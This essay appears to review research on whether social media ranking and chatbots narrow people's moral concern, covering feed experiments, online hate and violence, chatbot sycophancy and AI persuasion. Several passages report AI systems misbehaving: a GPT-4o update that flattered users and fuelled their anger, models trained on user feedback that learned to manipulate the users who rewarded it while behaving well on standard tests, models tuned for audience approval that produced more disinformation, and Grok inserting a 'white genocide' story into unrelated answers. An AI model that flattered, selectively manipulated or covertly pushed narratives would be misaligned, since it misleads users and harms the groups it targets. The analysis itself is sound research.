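The new rankers cut the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20, but raised it on X by 0.32. An earlier field experiment had found that people used social media less when researchers hid toxic posts, so platforms sometimes have a commercial reason to keep hostility in the feed. But that reason may be weaker than critics assume, and X might even have gained from reducing hostility. A calmer feed isn't necessarily more pleasant, since users reported slightly worse experiences with the new rankers, by 0.038 SD.

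These experiments support premise 2, since changing what people read changed how they felt about an outgroup. They also give some reason to doubt premise 5, because the same technology can shift those feelings in the other direction. But they don't show that today's algorithms have made people more hostile than they would be without ranking. Testing that requires a comparison with the chronological feed.

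### Turning the algorithm on and off

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed in place of the ranked one for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms, but neither their political attitudes nor their affective polarization changed detectably. The results, published in 2023, were the best evidence available at the time, and they suggested that ranking had little effect on either.

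Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, show why that conclusion was premature. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American X users to spend about seven weeks on either the chronological or the algorithmic feed, chosen at random. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed. Among these people, turning the algorithm on shifted opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations overall. For example, those switched to the algorithmic feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively than those who stayed on the chronological one. Among people who had already been using the algorithm, turning it off did not shift opinions back.

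The accounts people followed may explain the difference. X's algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations, and people who had just switched to it began following conservative activists. Those accounts would have stayed in their feeds if they had switched back. By the end of the experiment, posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Most of Meta's participants had presumably used a ranked feed for years before the researchers removed it, so they may already have formed the habits that ranking encourages.

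This is useful evidence for premise 4 because it describes how a short exposure could have a long effect, but it isn't conclusive. People who seek out a chronological feed may differ from those who accept the default in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Gauthier and colleagues also didn't test the effect's persistence directly by turning the algorithm on and then off again for the same people.

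The accounts people follow also can't explain why Meta's researchers found no change in affective polarization, because turning X's algorithm on didn't change it either. The content of the feeds is a better explanation. Facebook's chronological feed contained less uncivil language but more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and the effects of these changes could have cancelled out. The later experiments that did shift feelings about the other party changed the mix of hostile, constructive or factual posts directly.

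### Party feeling and moral concern

Hardly any of these outcomes measure moral concern. Warmth towards a party's voters and comfort with having them as friends reflect partisan feeling, and people can help those they dislike. Views of Zelensky, or of how urgent inflation is, are political opinions, which people can change without caring less about Ukrainians or the poor.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge came closest to measuring moral concern, because its questions also covered empathy and violence. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024) registered the questions in *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* before the new rankers went live. The table gives the results for all five rankers combined.

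| What participants were rating | What it measures | Effect of the new rankers |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards each party's members, and comfort with having them as friends | Party feeling | Gap between parties down 0.027 SD |
| How hard it is, and how important, to see the other party's point of view | Perspective-taking | Up 0.012 SD, no clear effect |
| Whether it is acceptable to threaten the other party's leaders or use violence for political goals | Moral concern, in part | Support up 0.020 SD, no clear effect |
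| Whether most people can be trusted | General trust | Up 0.062 SD |

The violence questions come closest to moral concern, since they measure whether people accept a limit on what they may do to opponents. If concern had widened, support for violence should have fallen, and it didn't. In the questionnaire that Stray and colleagues print with their results, one of these questions is worded as being about violence *by* the other party. That may be a misprint, but if participants saw that wording, their answers to it are weak evidence of how much protection they think the other party deserves.

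The empathy questions measure understanding rather than concern, and a person can have the first without the second, as a good interrogator does when he sees things from the prisoner's point of view. The study was large enough that an improvement of more than about 0.07 SD is unlikely. The rise in trust is more encouraging, because Kirkland and colleagues found slightly larger moral circles among more trusting people. But even if trust caused that difference, a rise of 0.062 SD in trust would add about a twentieth of a point to a moral circle score out of 90.

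Political polarization can fall without people caring more about their opponents. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, about half of the fall came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, though neither half was statistically significant by itself.

None of the four experiments measured concern for foreigners, prisoners or animals, or tested whether participants would give anything up for someone else. Members of the opposing party are only one of the 30 entities on the Moral Expansiveness Scale, so a feed could narrow concern for refugees without changing feelings about the other party, and these experiments would not have detected it. Researchers could fix this cheaply by adding questions on these subjects to the same browser extensions, which would also make the extensions useful for monitoring.

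### Social media and violence

Attacks on minorities are better evidence of lost protection than people's feelings about a political party. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied 3,335 attacks on refugees in Germany from 2015 to early 2017. In weeks when the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany had more posts about refugees, attacks rose more in towns where many people used the page than in similar towns where few did.

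The attacks could have prompted the posts, or a frightening news story could have prompted both. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at weeks when Facebook had a national outage or a town lost its internet connection. The link between posts and attacks largely disappeared during these outages, even though the refugees and the news stories were still there. This is fairly strong evidence that access to social media contributed to some of the violence.

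The study is much weaker evidence about ranking. Facebook ranked everyone's feed, so there were no towns with a chronological feed for comparison, and a simple message board might have had the same effect. The researchers also had to estimate local Facebook use from the minority of users whose location was public. The posts may have emboldened people who already hated refugees, or helped them find one another, without reducing anybody's concern. That would resemble the change in norms after Trump's victory in 2016, though with far worse consequences for the victims.

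Two other studies support this. Müller and Schwarz found in *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (2023) that after Trump's first campaign began, anti-Muslim hate crimes rose more in US counties where more people used Twitter. To separate Twitter's effect from other local differences, they relied on the site's early popularity in places with ties to a 2007 festival in Texas. In Russia, Leonardo Bursztyn and three colleagues found that the social network VK increased ethnic hate crime, but only in cities where nationalist parties had been popular before it arrived. Nazi radio had likewise worked best where antisemitism was already strong.

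Facebook's role in Myanmar is the best-known case and one of the hardest to assess. In August 2017 the army began killing Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and burning their villages, and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. For many people in Myanmar, Facebook was practically the whole internet. The New York Times reported in 2018 that soldiers had secretly run pages about pop stars and other celebrities, built large audiences and then used them to spread rumours about Muslims. A UN fact-finding mission called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", and the company admitted that year that it hadn't done enough to prevent this. Amnesty International went further in 2022, arguing that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified the hatred.

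Amnesty may well be right, since anti-Rohingya posts could have drawn the kind of reaction that Facebook's ranking rewarded at the time. But soldiers also spread propaganda deliberately, and nobody has been able to separate its effect from that of the ranking. Researchers can't compare otherwise similar villages that saw different feeds, as Rwanda's hills let them do with radio reception. The persecution also began before Facebook became popular in Myanmar. A 1982 law had denied most Rohingya citizenship, and violence in 2012 drove about 140,000 people, most of them Rohingya, from their homes when few people in the country were online. In 2017, soldiers acting under orders did much of the killing.

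Facebook therefore probably wasn't necessary for the massacres, though it may have made the public readier to accept them. Very little on the platform countered the hatred. According to Reuters, Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts in early 2015, when millions of people in Myanmar were already using it.

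## Chatbots trained for user approval

Facebook could only show people in Myanmar posts that somebody had already written, whereas a chatbot writes its own messages, each for one person and usually seen by nobody else. Suppose Ruth has quarrelled with a co-worker and asks a chatbot who was right. The co-worker isn't there to give his side. If the company trained the chatbot on users' approval, the reply may well be sycophantic, agreeing with Ruth or flattering her at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The chatbot could therefore narrow her concern for the co-worker without showing her anything hostile.

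### How approval becomes a reward

Companies usually train a chatbot first to predict text and then to imitate example answers, often followed by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this last stage. The model writes answers to a prompt, and the company scores them with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and user approval. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

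Suppose the model can give Ruth two answers. The first says she did nothing wrong and scores 0.5 for quality. Of the users who get such answers, 12% press thumbs-up and 2% press thumbs-down, for a net approval of 0.10. The second says she probably owes her co-worker an apology. It scores 0.7 for quality but has a net approval of only 0.04. If the total is quality plus approval, the second answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.60. If approval counts five times as much, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.0 to 0.9, even though nobody told the system to flatter users.

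Judging a chatbot by return visits could have the same effect, since users who feel judged may not come back. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but that it doesn't aim to hold their attention.

A chatbot can also adapt its tactics to the user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes simulations in which models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate the few users who rewarded manipulation and behaved well with everyone else, a pattern that standard tests could easily miss.

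Whether users reward flattery seems to depend on what they want from a chatbot. In one study, 500 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*). When asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. But in an experiment on practical and economic decisions, people rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful than an ordinary one (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*). A company that optimizes for approval may therefore end up with a chatbot that flatters users most when they talk about their own lives.

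### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. One of the changes was an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days, and admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

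Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the update liked it. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report reprinted in Khaleej Times, users preferred this version's answers to those of rival versions and were more likely to come back every day.

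This is the clearest real case of training a chatbot for user approval making it sycophantic, although OpenAI changed several things at once and offered only an early diagnosis. The company thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

User ratings may not be the main cause of sycophancy in chatbots generally. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported that people, and models trained to predict their choices, sometimes prefer a well-written answer that confirms a mistake to one that corrects it. Many researchers concluded that training on preferences makes models sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small open models after each stage of training. Before any preference training, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after it.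 Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These models learned from pairs of better and worse answers rather than from live users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or return visits, so OpenAI's diagnosis could still be right. But a company that ignored its users' ratings might still produce a flattering chatbot if it trained the chatbot on flattering example answers.

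### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models from September 2026. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. Every model gave, on average, more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but sycophancy had shown no clear upward trend since 2024. Google's Gemini models became more sycophantic in generation 2.5 but returned to their earlier level in 3.0, according to *The Granularity Gap* (2026).

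Newer models do better on simple tests, such as whether they abandon a correct answer when a user objects. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), several recent models almost never failed such tests. But one of them accepted the writer's framing of events half the time when given ten posts by people whom others had judged to be in the wrong. This sample is small, but the result suggests that companies have fixed models' obvious errors sooner than their subtler tendency to side with the user.

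### Training models to win an audience

Campaigns and advertisers may want a model that pleases a crowd rather than one user. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of a message, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winning version. In the variant shown here, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

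| Share of messages that contained | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Populist rhetoric (campaign messages) | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation (campaign messages) | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour (posts) | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation (posts) | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Most of these problems grew even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou report that disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6%, but this was an increase from only 1.7% to 4.8%. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell.

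The populist rhetoric matters most for moral concern because it can present opponents as enemies. One trained model wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our constitution". But the increase was only two or three percentage points, and the voters were simulated. El and Zou checked their results with real people only for sales pitches, and those people chose the trained model's version 56% of the time. This supports premise 3 only modestly, since nobody tested whether such messages made readers care less about anyone.

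### Advice after a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how sycophantic messages affect people. They first showed that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Some of their material came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases when the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

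In the first of three experiments, 804 Americans imagined being the person at fault in one of four such conflicts. They read a reply that either defended or criticised what they had done, then rated how willing they would be to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. Willingness was 28% lower among those who read the reply that defended them. In the second experiment, with 801 people, it was 21% lower, and whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply made no clear difference.

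In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who got the flattering chatbot were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, a gap of about half a point on a seven-point scale. They were also 25% more convinced they had been right. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint included only the first and third experiments, and the published version reports the same effects for both.

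Participants also wrote to the other person, and 50% of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. The flattering replies mentioned the other person and their perspective less often, which may partly explain the difference. Yet participants trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

These figures compare flattery with criticism, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues included one in a separate experiment with 1,099 people. Compared with the neutral chatbot, a single conversation with the sycophantic one didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective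 less. The two studies measured different outcomes, so this result doesn't refute the earlier one, but it suggests that flattery alone has a smaller effect than the 28% figure implies.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. All 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot, and some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly reduced their trust but didn't clearly change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The study doesn't replicate the effect of sycophancy, because every participant used the sycophantic chatbot. But this one easily added opposing influence, of the kind premise 5 is about, seems too weak to cancel that effect.

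### From friends to strangers

These conflicts were mostly with friends, partners, relatives or colleagues. A person who won't apologise to her sister may still care about her, since the chatbot may have persuaded her that she did nothing wrong. None of the participants answered questions about refugees, prisoners or animals.

Self-centred advice might still affect how people treat strangers, if months of hearing only their own side weaken their habit of imagining anyone else's. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one or none, and having the chatbot users discuss only their private lives for several months. Afterwards, all participants would complete the Moral Expansiveness Scale and decide how much of their own money to give to strangers and to members of a group they dislike. If the sycophantic-chatbot group gave less than the neutral-chatbot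 group, and still did so some months later, that would be good evidence for premises 3 and 4.

One existing experiment partly addresses this question. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned 1,364 participants either to talk to a chatbot 12 times over three weeks or to a control group that used none. Those with the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), and almost as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. But they spent as much time with other people and were no less willing to admit that they might be wrong. If self-centredness were spreading, one might have expected that willingness to fall first.

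Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, could have stronger effects because people talk to them for longer and grow attached to them. People can get attached to general-purpose chatbots too. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it would retire GPT-4o, users protested and the company kept it for paying customers. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also ran a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people and found that those who used ChatGPT more tended to be lonelier and to socialise less. This may be because lonely people use it more, and the trial measured loneliness and dependence rather than concern for others.

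Sycophancy could reduce concern for strangers directly, without first affecting how users treat their friends, when the user's quarrel is with strangers. If someone complains to a chatbot about the asylum seekers housed on his street, it may tell him that his anger is understandable and say little about why they came. This would be easy to test by repeating Cheng and colleagues' live study with conflicts with strangers.

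### Flattering generous people

A chatbot that agrees with everyone encourages kind users as well as unkind ones, so it can push them apart without changing their average generosity. Suppose 500 users are inclined to give a stranger $1 and another 500 to give $2, and flattery moves the first group down 20 cents and the second up 20 cents. The groups then give 80 cents and $2.20. The average stays at $1.50, but the gap grows from $1 to $1.40. The wider gap could still do harm, because a few very hostile people can have a large effect, as the militia leaders in Rwanda did.

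There is some evidence of this in politics. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an experiment in which political conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, ordinary models did not have this effect in that experiment.

Conlon and Schwardmann's own study is the broadest test of the idea. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, which included sharing $3 with a stranger, paying into a common fund and redistributing a contest winner's prize. They said which way they were leaning and then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none. The ordinary chatbot supported the user's leaning in 62% of its arguments. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have been without it, and the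 same was true of moral decisions. The more sycophantic chatbot had no such effect, and it didn't push people apart either. Most of the 249 experts surveyed for the study had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

The researchers' explanation is that even a biased adviser mentions things people hadn't considered, and that regular users have learned to discount the flattery. The conversations lasted at most four minutes, and the decisions involved small sums and anonymous strangers rather than groups that anyone hated. The pooled result also doesn't show whether people became less generous on average, since most of the 30 decisions didn't involve generosity.

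The average depends on what a chatbot flatters. If it agrees with users' opinions, it will encourage generous people as well as selfish ones. If it protects their self-image, it will tell people who feel guilty that they have done nothing wrong, which pushes nearly everyone the same way. Cheng and colleagues count such reassurance as sycophancy, as when a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you". In the three-week experiment, the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the neutral one's, but the researchers had chosen topics such as ending a friendship or refusing to help, where many users were probably already leaning that way. A more informative test would be to have someone like Ruth ask chatbots whether she is doing too little for refugees.

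## AI systems that argue for a moral view

A sycophantic chatbot mostly reinforces what Ruth already thinks. Someone could instead build a chatbot to change her mind about who deserves concern, which is the "by design" route in premise 3. That chatbot would have to argue well, and Ruth would have to spend time discussing the subject with it.

### Out-arguing the professionals

There is little doubt that AI can argue well. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people how far they agreed with one of ten proposals for British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, without knowing whether it was a human or an AI. The AI models raised agreement by 13 to 14 points more than a non-political chat did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary people recruited online and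 6.9 for professional canvassers. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters' average rose only to 9.7 points. The AI normally sent almost 300 words at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters.

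The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Some of these claims were false, and some models were much less accurate than the humans. If false beliefs can narrow moral concern, as Buchanan and Powell argue, these errors matter because AI is best at giving people reasons to believe things.

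The ten proposals included admitting more immigrants even if this strained public services, and punishing peaceful protesters more harshly if they block roads. The AI was more persuasive than the humans on all ten, so it can probably argue for or against a particular group's interests. But agreeing with a policy requires no sacrifice, and Hackenburg and his co-authors note earlier research in which the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got people to act.

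They therefore ran a further experiment with real money. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children competed with an AI to persuade people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 17.2 pence more. The canvassers might have done better face to face, where they normally work. Giving up a few pence of unexpected money is also a small sacrifice. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) also found that social media posts by an AI raised slightly more for cancer charities than posts by students of behavioural science or by amateurs competing for a reward, though each participant had only 10 cents to give.

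These experiments used AI to argue on behalf of strangers, so they support the idea in premise 5 that AI could widen moral concern as well as narrow it.

### Rules and outcomes

Moral convictions might be harder to change than views on pensions or protests. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules, such as never deliberately sacrificing a person, and the other favored whatever would produce the most well-being overall.

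They measured people's moral leanings with 20 dilemmas. In the first ten, harming someone does more good than harm, and in the second ten it doesn't. Someone who cares only about outcomes rejects the harm only in the second ten, while someone who follows a rule against harm rejects it in all 20. Suppose Ruth rejects the harm in nine of the second ten and six of the first ten. Her outcome score is the difference, 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Her rule score is 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 0.86, which estimates how often she rejects harm when outcomes don't decide her answer.

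In the first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with the chatbot they had been randomly assigned, then answered again. Those who talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 SD higher on rules than the other group, and those who talked to the outcome-based chatbot scored 0.98 SD higher on outcomes. Two weeks later the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73 SD.

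Those are large effects for a single session, but the final test used the same 20 dilemmas that people had discussed with the chatbot. Some people may only have remembered what they had decided about each case. A test with new dilemmas would show whether their principles had changed. About a fifth of the people recruited dropped out before the end.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group that answered without a chatbot, and again each chatbot pulled people towards its own principles. Participants then considered 11 policies that the chatbots hadn't mentioned. According to Lyu and colleagues, the rule-based chatbot made people less willing to vote for all 11 by raising their rule scores. This is a statistical estimate of one way the chatbot could have affected votes, not a direct comparison of how the groups would vote. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect.

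A stronger commitment to rules or to outcomes doesn't make a moral circle wider or narrower. A rule against killing may cover only one's own nation, and someone can maximise well-being while counting only that of compatriots. It is also hard to tell from the policy results whether moral concern widened or narrowed. The rule-based chatbot seems to have reduced support for harsh interrogation of terrorists, which would harm prisoners, but also for compulsory organ donation, which would save patients.

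### A chatbot that always pushed towards the middle

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and subtly tried to change the rating. For the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as cats and dogs.

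The chatbot argued for leniency when someone had given a rating above 5 and for strictness when the rating was below 5. High ratings fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation, and were 6.81 two weeks later. Low ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, although these figures come from only 26 people.

Ratings like these tend to drift towards the middle even without persuasion, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose Ruth's view of a manager who promotes an incompetent relative varies between 6 and 8 with her mood. If she says 8 today, she will probably give a lower rating next time. Since the chatbot also always pushed towards the middle, drift and persuasion would look the same.

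To separate them, Teng and colleagues looked at ratings of acts that people hadn't discussed. Those ratings barely moved during the session, whether they had started high or low, so the chatbot probably caused the immediate changes. But two weeks later, the high ratings of undiscussed acts had clearly fallen, and the low ones had risen somewhat. The researchers conclude that persuasion lasted, because the high ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed where they were while the undiscussed ones fell. But this also means that the difference between discussed and undiscussed acts shrank. Premise 4 depends on how much of that difference remained after two weeks, and this study is too small to estimate that with any confidence.

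The chatbot had no lasting overall effect on how severely participants wanted to punish wrongdoers. None of the eight acts concerned foreigners, animals or a disliked minority. A chatbot that makes people more forgiving of a teacher who hits children might weaken a norm that protects children, but neither this study nor the one on rules and outcomes measured how widely participants extended moral concern.

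### Telling people that immigrants are different

*Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026) came closer to a direct test. It analysed the answers of 658 white, non-Latino Americans who had talked with GPT-4o for five rounds. Participants began by writing a sentence or two about how different groups should coexist in a country with many immigrants from Latin America.

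The chatbot then argued to one group that these immigrants were fellow Americans with a shared future. It argued to a second group that people could be both American and Latin American, and that the country gained from this. It argued to a third that immigrants and white Americans were separate peoples, emphasising language barriers, conflicting values and the difficulty of living together. A control group talked about technology instead.

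Afterwards, participants said how they saw the immigrants and how likely they were to help them over the next six months, either by donating (money or clothes, for example) or by acting on their behalf (such as by signing a petition). They could also leave an email address for up to three organisations that help immigrants. The table shows how each group differed from the control group, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

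| What the researchers measured | "Fellow Americans" | "Both" | "Separate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the immigrants as a separate group | −0.32* | −0.29* | −0.04 |
| Seeing them as both American and a distinct group | 0.07 | 0.39* | 0.10 |
| Seeing them simply as Americans | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Believing that diversity benefits society | 0.21 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Willingness to give | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
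| Willingness to act on their behalf | 0.24* | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Email sign-ups | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.13 |

The two inclusive chatbots made people less likely to see the immigrants as separate, while the divisive one had no detectable effect on any measure. But a nurse can think of a patient as foreign and still treat him as well as anyone else. The measures in the last three rows are closer to moral concern, and none of the chatbots changed them much.

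Jeboda and colleagues suggest that a single conversation loosens boundaries between groups more easily than it builds them. That would be good news, but the pattern in the experiment could have other explanations.

GPT-4o may have argued only weakly for division. Independent readers recognised 98% of its divisive conversations as divisive, so it did follow its instructions. However, a computer analysis found that talk of a shared American identity was about as common in those conversations as in the inclusive ones. Some of that similarity may only reflect the common subject. The instructions were also fairly mild, calling for reasoned argument instead of emotional appeals and focusing more on culture and social tension than on physical danger. Buchanan and Powell's theory implies that a chatbot that made people afraid of immigrants would do more harm than one that told them immigrants have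 different customs.

Participants may also have heard the chatbot's arguments before. The experiment took place amid intense political rhetoric against Latin American immigration, so five more messages may have added little to what people had already accepted or rejected. The control group's scores were well below the top of the scale, so participants could still have rated immigrants as more separate. The same chatbot might have more influence on opinions of a group that people know less about.

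The study had fewer participants than the 800 planned, but that is only part of the explanation. Even with the smaller sample, the margin of error rules out the divisive chatbot having increased the sense of separateness by more than about 0.17 SD, which is roughly half the reduction the inclusive chatbots produced. The result for email sign-ups is much less certain. Participants who had talked to the divisive chatbot signed up for an average of 0.17 organisations, compared with 0.27 in the control group. That difference could easily be chance, but the true effect could also be a fall of about a third of an SD.

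The evidence for the inclusive chatbots' benefits is weaker than it looks, because the researchers excluded participants after the conversations. They had planned to exclude anyone who couldn't say what the chatbot had mostly talked about. In the "fellow Americans" group, 65% failed this check, often because they thought the chatbot had been praising dual identities. The researchers relaxed the rule for that group, but still excluded 35% of it and 25% of the "both" group, compared with 8% of the "separate" group and 2% of the control group. People who resisted an inclusive message may have been more likely to misdescribe it and be excluded, which would exaggerate its effect. The null result for the divisive chatbot is more trustworthy, since that comparison excluded few people.

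Researchers seem to have run few other tests of chatbots that argue for exclusion, perhaps because they don't want to make participants more hostile. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), for example, the chatbots argued only on the side of immigrants. The direct evidence on whether AI can narrow the moral circle by argument therefore comes almost entirely from one mild message by one model, and it does not support premise 3.

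### Speaking for the other side

Some researchers have used chatbots to stand in for people the user would rather avoid. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had AI models play a typical supporter of the opposing American party. They first measured how much people disliked the idea of such a conversation. On average, participants found the idea of talking to a live opponent for three minutes about as unpleasant as reflecting on their own death for 9.65 minutes, compared with 5.06 minutes for an AI stand-in. This bears on premise 5, because influences that widen concern can't offset much if people avoid them.

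In one experiment, Democrats who had talked about the environment for ten minutes with an AI "Republican" rated real Republicans at 29 degrees of warmth out of 100. Those who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot rated them at 17. In another, 1,069 people from both parties had to choose between spending three minutes talking to a real opponent and three minutes contemplating death. Of those who had just discussed immigration with an AI playing an opponent, 67% chose to talk, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs. The conversations changed what some people were willing to do, at least in the next few minutes.

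When the researchers followed 1,104 Democrats for a week, the effect on warmth fell from 0.46 SD to 0.05 SD, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. Combining these participants with those from the earlier experiment on Democrats gives an effect of 0.12 SD after a week. Warmth towards a party is also a poor measure of moral concern, as it was in the experiments on feeds.

The stand-ins seem to have worked mainly by correcting false beliefs about the other party. Democrats had assumed that Republicans on average opposed environmentally friendly products, but Republicans moderately supported them. The AI "Republican" understated this support, expressing views about 0.6 SD less green than those of real Republicans, but it was more accurate than the Democrats' assumptions. Lira Luttges and colleagues recognise that such distortion could entrench stereotypes instead. Someone who began with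 an accurate picture of the other party might come away thinking worse of it, even though nobody had designed the chatbot to divide people.

Correcting a false belief can also reduce hostility towards an ethnic group. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,224 Americans who believed at least one such theory, for instance that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Some discussed the theory with an AI model instructed to debunk it, some talked to the AI about working from home, and some only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. On a 100-point scale, belief fell 13 points more in the debunking group than in the group that discussed working from home. Calling the belief dangerous reduced it much less than the debunking did.

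Debunking the theories didn't clearly change how participants as a whole felt about Jews, but among the 266 who started with an unfavourable view, ratings rose 7 points more than in the comparison group. Rabb and colleagues contacted participants again after about five weeks and estimated that half of each effect remained. A simpler comparison of the groups at that point still shows a clear effect on belief, but not on feelings about Jews.

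If removing a false belief reduces hostility, planting one might increase it. Hackenburg and his co-authors cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories as well as to reject them. Rabb and his co-authors cite a small British experiment in which people became more prejudiced against Jews after reading a conspiracy theory about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Together, these results make it plausible that an AI could narrow concern by spreading false stories about a minority, and they support premise 3 better than anything in the experiment with the divisive chatbot. But the evidence that AI can persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories and the evidence that reading one can increase prejudice come from different experiments, and no participant in either had to decide how to treat a Jewish person.

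### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, participants discussed a subject that someone else had chosen. Ordinary users choose their own subjects, so a company would have to find a way to raise one they hadn't mentioned. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. This was a frightening story about an outgroup, the kind of message premise 3 describes, but Grok raised it so clumsily that users noticed at once.

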